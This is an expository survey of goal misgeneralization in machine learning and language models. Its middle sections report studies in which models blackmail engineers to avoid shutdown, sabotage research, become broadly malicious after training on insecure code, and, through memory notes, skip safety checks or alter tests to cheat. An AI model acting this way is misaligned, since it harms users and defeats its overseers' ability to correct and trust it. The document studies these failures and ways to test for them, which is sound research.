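The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for faults in the feedback, such as those caused by an engineer's mistakes in training. It distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The two can be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that would explain how to rob a grocery store. Its developers wanted it to be harmless but had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. Shah and colleagues suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model misgeneralized, and if not, the feedback was at fault.

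The essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects that the term "misgeneralization" merges two further failures. In its example, two AI systems tell jokes and bring flowers during training. One pursues "happiness", but its concept of happiness differs from the human one in extreme cases, so once it is powerful enough it confines people and drugs them with opiates. The other has a mixture of goals other than happiness, such as acquiring energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behaviour in training but stopped doing so when conditions changed.

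According to the essay, the first problem requires a way to correct the system's concept, and the second requires a way to make the system pursue a given concept at all. The essay calls the term especially misleading for the second problem. Humans who use contraception have not misgeneralized a concept of genetic fitness, because evolution never gave them that concept as a goal. The essay also argues that merging the problems makes both easier to dismiss. A system can understand a concept without pursuing it, but people may dismiss both problems by assuming that a more intelligent system would understand what "happiness" means.

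Steven Byrnes replied that "generalization" can describe what a system does in new situations after training in others, and that "mis-" means wrong by the programmer's standard. Another commenter agreed but found "misgeneralization" unhelpful because it suggests there is one natural way to generalize correctly. The commenter proposed "malgeneralization" instead, but conceded that people might think it implies malice.

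One of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiments drew the distinction differently, arguing that if drugged "happiness" would also earn reward, the first system is doing well by its training objective and the fault is misspecification. On this view, only the second system misgeneralizes. The researcher also admitted that the team's definition of goal misgeneralization has flaws, including that it extends a reward function beyond the training distribution. Another objection to the essay's distinction was that both systems acquired a wrong goal, and whether that goal is one concept or a mixture may be a matter of degree.

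The behavioural meaning of "goal" is adequate for the coin and maze experiments, because the researchers measured where agents went and did not claim to have found a concept inside them. But it is not enough to determine which remedy a system needs. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had different targets, so even a small network may be too complicated to describe as having a single coherent wrong goal.

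## Written demonstrations as examples for language models

A language model predicts how a text continues, and people can show it examples in two ways. They can put a few worked examples in the prompt before a new case, and the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged, which is called *in-context learning*. They can also *fine-tune* the model, training it further on many examples so that the effect lasts beyond one prompt.

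With both methods, the examples fit more than one target, but the likely rival targets differ from those for an image network or a maze agent. Pretraining on vast amounts of text makes many features easy for a language model to use, including the motives and characters of writers. A model shown a polite reply could learn a rule about wording, a reason for being polite, or the character of someone who would write that way.

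### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the problem, used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, one with only pretraining and one further trained to follow instructions. A typical prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so both sentiment and topic predicted every label. For negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews, sentiment and topic predicted different labels.

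For a feature $h$, the researchers measured the share of separating cases on which the model's answer $f(x)$ matched that feature:

$$
h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)].
$$

The two features disagree on every test case, so their accuracies add up to 100 per cent, and 50 per cent means no preference.

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food". The image networks had favoured a large patch of colour over a small pattern, but the language models favoured the more abstract feature. In tasks that compared two passages, the purely pretrained model tended to rely on shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-trained model relied on meaning. Neither model had a clear preference when labelling toxic comments.

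Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature, such as length or punctuation. The entries are the percentage of answers that followed that feature, averaged over tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Pretrained only | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Instruction naming the feature | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Labels such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
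| Stock explanation after each example | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Separating cases in place of half the examples | 65.5 | 51.6 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where eight of the 16 examples contradicted the usual feature. A learner that strictly followed the evidence would have scored 100 per cent, but the instruction-trained model's answers were split almost evenly. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a familiar task, instead of working out the rule from the examples.

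Instructions worked best for features connected with meaning. An instruction raised the instruction-trained model's score from 28.7 to 70.7 per cent when it had to sort passages by whether they came from government documents or fiction, but lowered its score from 39.2 to 35.4 per cent when it had to sort them by shared words. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models follow instructions.

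### A charter and the lowest price

In *alignment midtraining*, a developer continues a model's pretraining on documents that describe the motives it should have, before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Several targets can fit the same demonstrations, and the developer hopes the documents will determine which one the model learns. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to ships' crews.

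The dispatcher can follow a charter or minimize cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The dispatcher chooses the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, using three further rules to break ties. Price does not affect the choice. In one demonstration, the voyage required a skill of 4.

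| Crew | Skill | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest crew, so the answer "Kest" fits both targets. If Uvara had asked for 350 coins, the two targets would have given different answers.

The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about the charter. After the model had also been trained to follow instructions in general, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest. They trained other copies instead on documents about profit-maximizing dispatchers or, as a control, on unrelated text. In the test, the crew that the charter required cost on average about one and a half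 times as much as the cheapest crew.

Each entry gives the percentage of answers that followed the charter, then the percentage that named the cheapest crew. The rest named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous demonstrations only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
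| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The method worked when all the demonstrations were ambiguous. After training on identical demonstrations, one model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, depending on what each had trained on earlier. The control model followed price somewhat more often than the charter.

### When a few examples point the other way

The method failed when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points more than the control. Increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised the model's rate only to 17 per cent. The few contrary demonstrations almost erased the effect of the earlier training, whereas maze agents kept some preference for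 their first goal after training on a second.

Only those 164 demonstrations distinguished the two targets, and all of them favoured profit, the wrong one. In CoinRun, a similar share of levels that distinguished the targets had greatly reduced the agents' mistakes, but those levels favoured the right target.

A few separating cases can also help the developer. When 164 demonstrations favoured the charter, the control model followed it 77 per cent of the time instead of 37, although it had not trained on any documents about the charter. Where developers can write such cases and know the right answers, a small number may have most of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. But the same 164 demonstrations only weakened, and did not reverse, the preference for the cheapest crew in the model trained on documents about profit.

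The pattern was similar in two smaller models, though the documents had less effect on ambiguous demonstrations. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect. The researchers trained most versions only once, so small differences between the entries mean little.

The charter-trained model with 2 per cent conflicting demonstrations followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the model without them. Conversation did not reveal this failure, because both models could recite the charter, answer questions about its clauses and state a preference for rules over profit about equally well. A model's statements about its motives can therefore be poor evidence of its learned target.

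About half of the charter documents also contained demonstrations, in the form of worked cases. The program that wrote them was free to include cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest. In a test on a 12-billion-parameter model, the usual documents raised charter-following after ambiguous demonstrations from 22 to 65 per cent, while documents that only described the charter raised it to 37 per cent. Much of the effect of midtraining thus came from showing examples earlier and in another form.

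### Rules that appear in no demonstration

Developers also hope that midtraining will teach conduct that nobody can demonstrate. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of choosing a crew that always followed the charter's seven rules, even when another crew was cheaper. Two of the rules never decided the answer in these demonstrations. The models learned the other five almost perfectly, with or without the midtraining documents. On the two undemonstrated rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19 to 53 per cent and a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 26 to 37 per cent.

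In another experiment, more demonstrations made the models follow undemonstrated rules less often. The researchers invented a programming language, "Python 4", with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on solutions that used four of the rules and left out four others. The entries show how often, in per cent, GLM-4.5-Air used the rules in problems designed to call for them.

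| Fine-tuning examples | Demonstrated rules | Undemonstrated rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| 256 | 90.4 | 67.8 |
| 1,024 | 91.2 | 49.6 |

The solutions fit both the target "write Python 4" and the rival "write ordinary Python with these four changes". If fine-tuning moved the model towards the rival, that would explain the fall in the last column. General forgetting could also cause it, although the model did not forget the demonstrated rules.

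### Documents that change what demonstrations teach

*Model Spec Midtraining*, a method that Li, Wichers and colleagues published in 2026, had given more encouraging results. In one experiment, two models are trained on demonstrations of a preference for cream cheese. Before that, one model is trained on documents that connect this preference with affordability, and the other on documents that connect it with America. If the documents change how the demonstrations generalize, the first model should favour affordable things in general and the second should become more pro-American.

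Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models. Documents about America might make a model more pro-American without any demonstrations, so they isolated the joint effect. Let $T$ be the strength of the broader preference, with subscripts for documents ($D$), demonstrations ($E$), both or neither:

$$
\text{joint effect} = T_{DE} - T_{E} - T_{D} + T_{0}.
$$

If documents alone add 0.10 and demonstrations alone add 0.05, the two together must add more than 0.15 for the joint effect to be positive. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest, 0.199, was for affordability in a model that showed no joint effect for America. Documents can therefore change what a model learns from demonstrations, but not reliably in models of this size.

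The method did better in tests of *agentic misalignment*, which place a model in a fictional situation where it could cause harm, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Baines and colleagues ran these tests on the models released with the original study. Qwen2.5-32B acted harmfully in 67 per cent of cases before the extra training, 48 per cent after training on demonstrations alone and 3 per cent after training on documents and demonstrations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 51, 14 and 11 per cent, so the documents added little.

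When the researchers retrained Qwen2.5 with 2 per cent of the demonstrations reversed, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent with the documents, and was 65 per cent without them. The documents gave much more protection here than in the dispatch experiment. A likely reason is that the other 98 per cent of the demonstrations supported the documents, whereas in the dispatch experiment the demonstrations favoured neither target.

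### Demonstrations with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced agentic misalignment in its models. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good conduct in situations like those it would be tested on. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only responses in which the AI did not take the unethical option. They then measured the trained model's average rate of harmful actions in three tests, which offered opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

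| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3 |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers generated them with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The AI declined the unethical option in both sets of examples, but it explained its decision more often in the set generated with these instructions. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible answer, because the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking.

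The most efficient examples were the ones least like the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. Three million tokens of this data did as well as about 28 times as much data that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its conduct. Training on situations close to the test lowered the measured rate without comparable improvement elsewhere. It also made the test less useful for finding other faults.

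The content of the answers mattered more than the topic. An AI system had revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no added training. This comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the revision could also have improved the advice itself or made the adviser seem more principled.

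Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the test. A large set of these reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and in these experiments the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Baines and colleagues found that the charter documents had little effect after reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks. They also report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such effects tended to disappear during training in reasoning. The results may differ because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless conduct, in line with the documents, while the ambiguous dispatch tasks gave no reason to prefer the charter to profit.

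### A general character from narrow examples

Narrow examples can also teach a general target that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), it affected about 20 per cent of responses from GPT-4o and about 50 per cent from the newer GPT-4.1.

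Examples of insecure code fit both a narrow target, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "behave like someone who means harm". Questions unrelated to code can show which target the model learned. A control experiment supports the idea that a model can pick up the writer's apparent intentions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A teacher who asks for flawed code has a good use for it, so the examples no longer suggest a malicious author.

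The malicious character probably comes from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) identified internal features that cause the misbehaviour, searched a million web documents for text that activates them, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards.

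A model might learn the broad target because it is easier to learn than the narrow one, a view that *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues. A narrow rule has to specify when to misbehave, whereas a character already present in the model needs only strengthening. If so, developers cannot rely on narrow examples to have narrow effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, perhaps because each new subject is evidence against a rule confined to the others.

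The explanation is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Good character from narrow examples

If training on bad medical advice can make a model worse in general, training on good medical advice might make it better. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported a test of this idea at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, using reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. An AI system generated realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for rewarding 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5 per cent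 of training, and the rest was ordinary material. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary material alone.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, the average gain was only 3.6 points.

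A narrower version added only conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. On impossible programming tasks, which a model can only appear to solve by cheating, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a broad measure of misalignment, the score also rose, from 0.840 to 0.877 (higher is better), but this could be chance.

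The researchers then reused the conversations from all the fields but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the traits. Rewarding the traits had improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, but this produced no significant gain on any of them. The subjects of the conversations therefore cannot explain the gains.

Greater caution explains at most a small part of the improvement. The model trained on all the fields refused more often than the other model, in 23.9 per cent of cases in the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2, and in 2.7 per cent of everyday conversations compared with 1.5. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the cases that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. They acknowledge that the evaluations may share features with the training, such as the need for honesty, so the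 model may be generalizing less far than the change of subject suggests.

### Generalizing too far from remembered tasks

Language models that act as agents can now keep notes between sessions, so a user's ordinary requests become examples for later work. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied cases where nobody intends any harm. In one experiment, users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note about this, and a new session began with a high-stakes task, such as changing the details of a large payment.

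Without memory, the agents skipped a necessary check less than 1 per cent of the time. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it 66 to 81 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 35 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task. The researchers designed these simulated tasks to expose the problem, so the rates do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The agent can make the error when writing the note or when using it. Of 599 notes, 93 per cent gave broader permission than the user had. Agents often recorded "Don't ask about this" as a rule never to ask. An accurate record reduces the problem but does not remove it, since agents given the full transcript of the earlier session still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of cases.

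A stronger model is not necessarily safer. In another experiment, agents first repaired outdated software tests, a task where changing the test was the right thing to do. Their notes from this work raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a programming benchmark from 29 to 74 per cent, but raised Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose from 18 to 19 per cent.

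### Character, reason or surface form

These results have three competing explanations. Examples may teach a model to copy their surface form, give it a reason that it then applies to other cases, or select a character it already knows from pretraining.

Surface form explains some of the failures well. In a set of cases where the test was correct and the software was broken, agents with notes often altered the test to hide the fault. In 79 per cent of these alterations, they changed the expected value to match the faulty output, the same edit that had been right in the earlier sessions. The loss of the Python 4 rules that the examples did not demonstrate also looks like imitation of the examples. But surface form cannot explain why the same insecure code has different effects inside and outside a security course, or why advice to users prevents blackmail better than examples of an AI declining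 to do harm.

Some evidence that training selects a character comes from an intervention inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that suppressing a component present before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Kutasov and colleagues found a related effect in Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model seems to have learned good conduct partly as a trait of the character named Claude.

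The dispatch experiment fits this explanation less well. If the 164 conflicting demonstrations had selected a profit-seeking character, the model should have talked like one, but it kept endorsing the charter while choosing the cheapest crew. Each demonstration contained only one line naming a crew, so the demonstrations may have revealed too little about the dispatcher to affect how the model talked.

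Reasons are the hardest to assess separately, because an explanation also reveals something about the person who gives it. Anthropic's results could mean that the model learned ethical principles or that it learned to play a thoughtful adviser. One way to tell would be to have characters with different motives give the same reasons, then test the model on dilemmas where the principles and the character lead to different actions.

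Merely mentioning a reason seems to have little effect. Baines and colleagues added phrases to the ambiguous demonstrations so that the dispatcher signed off its decision as made under the charter. The 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter about as often as it did without these phrases.

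## Tests that separate the intended target from a known rival

Anyone who suspects a particular rival target can usually test for it with a few hundred well-chosen cases. Moving the coin away from the end of the level was a simple test. A fuller test varies the intended feature and the suspected cue independently to show how strongly the system responds to each.

### Crossing the suspected cue with the intended feature

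The tester first lists the attributes that differ between the source examples and the deployment cases. For pinned and live butterflies, these might include the background, wing position, camera angle, lighting and the pin. The attributes that varied with the label in training matter most. An attribute is easiest to test if the tester can change it without changing the right answer or hiding the evidence for it. Changing the background meets this condition, but folding the wings can hide the evidence.

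The tester then finds or makes cases that combine each value of the attribute with each value of the intended feature. Crossing six yes-or-no attributes with two species all at once would give $2^7 = 128$ cells, or 6,400 photographs at 50 per cell. Crossing each attribute with the species separately would give six tables of four cells, or 1,200 photographs. The smaller set could miss a system that responds only to a combination of attributes, such as a pin on a white background.

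Suppose a hospital suspects that its classifier for collapsed lungs responds to the chest drain used to treat them. Real patients include all four combinations of collapsed or expanded lung, with or without a drain, because some have not yet been treated and others still have the drain after the lung has re-expanded. The hospital collects 50 X-rays of each combination. The entries show how many of each 50 the classifier labels "collapsed" under three possible outcomes.

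| X-rays | Intended target | Rival target | Weak ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 48 | 49 | 33 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 47 | 4 | 32 |
| Healthy lung, drain | 3 | 46 | 17 |
| Healthy lung, no drain | 2 | 1 | 16 |

Let $r_{cd}$ be the share of "collapsed" answers in a cell, with $c = 1$ for a collapsed lung and $d = 1$ for a drain. The average effects of the lung and the drain on the answer are

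$$
E_{\text{lung}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{11} - r_{01}) + (r_{10} - r_{00})\big], \qquad
E_{\text{drain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{11} - r_{10}) + (r_{01} - r_{00})\big].
$$

The system with the intended target has a lung effect of 0.90 and a drain effect of 0.02. The system with the rival target has effects of 0.06 and 0.90, and the system with weak ability has effects of 0.32 and 0.02. With 50 cases per cell, chance can shift an effect by up to about 0.14, so the test would expose heavy reliance on the drain but might miss slight reliance.

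Held-out accuracy could even favour the wrong system here. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the original collection had a drain, and nobody else did, all the held-out X-rays would belong to the first and last rows. In those rows, the system with the rival target is right in 98 of 100 cases, and the system with the intended target is right in 96.

### A control for weak ability

The weak system is easy to recognize in this example because the X-rays are equally hard to read in every row. In real data, the collapse may be hardest to see in the X-rays without a drain, because doctors often leave a small collapse untreated. A classifier that misses those cases could be responding to the lung but detecting small collapses poorly.

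The false alarms help to settle this. Faint collapses cannot explain 46 false alarms among the 50 healthy patients with a drain, because none of those patients has a collapsed lung. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, relies on this kind of comparison. It takes real training examples whose correct label contradicts the suspected cue, and measures how often the model still gives the label that goes with the cue. It then compares this rate, $r_1$, with the rate when the cue is absent, $r_0$. The usual test statistic is

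$$
z = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}},
$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups and $r$ is the rate in both groups together. Values above 1.64 are significant at the 5 per cent level. For the healthy patients in the example, $z$ is 9.0 for the system with the rival target and 0.2 for the weak one. This check is cheap because it requires no new cases, but it cannot be run if the cue and the label always went together in training.

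As a better control, the hospital can train a second copy of the system on X-rays in which drains are equally common among healthy and collapsed lungs, so that a drain doesn't predict a collapse. If this copy finds 45 of the 50 untreated collapses, the X-rays contain enough evidence to detect them, and the first system's score of 4 suggests a wrong target. If the copy also finds only a few, the low score may mean only that the collapses are hard to detect on these X-rays.

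Without a control, testers can easily blame the background for ordinary mistakes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested 18 versions of CLIP on images with controlled variations, reports that most failures were confusions between similar categories. It concludes that raw accuracy poorly distinguishes errors about the object from errors due to the background. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that, for newer models that answer questions about images, total test scores often hide whether an answer depended on the object or on the scene around it.

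### How many clean cases are enough

A system may follow the intended target almost always and the rival only occasionally, so a tester who sees no failures needs to know how common they could still be. If the true failure rate is $\pi$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-\pi)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, used this to find the highest rate of side effects compatible with a small medical trial in which none occurred. They set the chance equal to a small number $\alpha$ and solve for the rate:

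$$
(1-\pi_u)^n = \alpha, \qquad \pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.
$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 300$, the upper bound $\pi_u$ is 0.99 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher, 300 cases without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. Drug safety specialists often use the approximation $3/n$, known as the rule of three.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
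| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

A single failure among 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public sets of harmful requests. If a model answers one such request in 1,000 harmfully, a set of 313 requests has a 73 per cent chance of producing no harmful answers, and a set of 520 has a 59 per cent chance. It takes about 3,000 requests to bring that chance below 5 per cent, but the largest set reviewed had 2,100.

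Only cases in which the rival would cause a failure count towards $n$. If the hospital's classifier made no mistakes on all 200 X-rays, the bound would be 1.5 per cent for the whole mixture but 5.8 per cent for untreated collapses, because the test contained only 50 of those. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups of patients in the same way. The hospital needs 300 X-rays of untreated collapses to bring their bound down to 1 per cent.

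The cases must also be independent. Ten edited versions of each of 30 X-rays are not 300 independent cases, because a classifier that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem in results published by AI developers. One of OpenAI's figures came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one of Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Some reports give "0%" without the number of cases or the rounding method, so a reader cannot tell whether there were any failures.

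The upper bound on an error rate can change considerably depending on what counts as one case. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false alarms, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the false-alarm rate. Counting each combination of component and test condition as a case gives 54 cases and a bound of 5.4 per cent. The paper bases its safety claim on the more cautious count of 20 and notes that even this bound does not cover new kinds of component. Similarly, 300 X-rays from one hospital support a bound only for patients and equipment like that hospital's.

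### Equally accurate models that diverge

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 showed that models with similar held-out accuracy can generalize differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out examples, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

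The researchers suspected that the model was using a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. Their test included cases where this shortcut gives the right answer and cases where it gives the wrong one. "The tourists by the actor called the authors" implies that the tourists called the authors, and every copy of the model scored at least 98 per cent on such sentences. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. When the subject and object were swapped like this, scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, while guessing would score 50.

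Most of the variation came from cases in which the second sentence reused the first one's words in a different arrangement. The copies behaved fairly consistently on the other main types of case, so their shared training determined only part of their behaviour. A later analysis, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes two groups among the copies. One made some use of sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words.

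D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same divergence with three kinds of *stress test*, which are designed to reveal behaviour that held-out accuracy does not show. A stratified test compares results for different groups of cases. A shifted test changes the whole test set, for example by adding noise. A contrastive test changes one thing about each case and compares the answers before and after. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, each with a different random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

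Copies can also appear to differ because a finite test set suits some of them better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task. Test error varied with a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated variation in true performance was only 0.21 points. Choosing copies by validation score made almost no difference for that model, since the top 15 per cent did just 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

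D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared the observed spread with the spread they would expect if errors fell randomly among the copies. Chance could account for the differences between the ResNet-50 copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but not on photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings ($p = 0.002$). For ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions, a similar check suggested real variation for one skin type and was consistent with chance for three others. The ranges McCoy and colleagues found are far too wide for chance to explain.

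The problem also arises in models with only two unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues describe a standard epidemic model in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. This is 0.2 a day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But the forecast share of people infected at the peak is about 30 per cent for the first pair and about 4.5 per cent for the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious can separate the two forecasts, but collecting more early counts cannot.

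A good result for one trained copy does not automatically hold for another, so developers who retrain a system before release need to repeat the test on the new copy.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

A test in new surroundings can show that a system fails but not why. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image recognizer photographs of cows. The recognizer identified a cow in a pasture with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

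These were illustrations. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on wildlife camera pictures from ten sites and tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others. The entries are the percentage of wrong answers.

| Images | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

Cropping removed most of the scenery and more than halved the errors at both familiar and new sites. The error rate at new sites was still more than twice that at familiar ones, so the scenery outside the crop cannot explain the whole gap. The lighting, type of camera and mixture of species also differed between sites. A tester would have to show the same animals against several backgrounds to isolate the background's effect.

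General benchmarks are also becoming a poorer guide to performance on scientific images. In November 2025, Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, compared 46 pretrained image models on ImageNet and on nine ecological tasks, such as identifying pressed plants, animals in camera-trap pictures and individual whales. Accuracy on ImageNet explained only 34 per cent of the variation in average ecological scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75 per cent on ImageNet, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.65. (Another passage in the paper gives the drop as 0.82 to 0.55.)

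BioCLIP 2, for example, scored 80.0 per cent on ImageNet, and the general-purpose model AIMv2 scored 86.7, but BioCLIP 2 averaged 41.7 on the ecological tasks against AIMv2's 36.9. Stevens estimates that when two models both score above 75 per cent on ImageNet, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the ecological tasks about 30 per cent of the time. The estimate uses a rough conversion, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the figure is closer to 36 per cent.

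Correlations tend to weaken when the comparison covers only high-scoring models, but those are the models that people now choose between. Stevens also left the models' features unchanged, and further training on each task might alter the ranking. The results show that someone choosing a model for camera traps should test it on camera-trap pictures. They do not establish that the models learned wrong targets, because many of the ecological tasks require finer distinctions than ImageNet does.

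### Edited and staged cases

When the combinations that separate two targets are rare or missing, a tester can create them by editing existing images. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) edits photographs to break up pairs of objects that usually appear together, then tests whether models that describe images report objects that aren't there.

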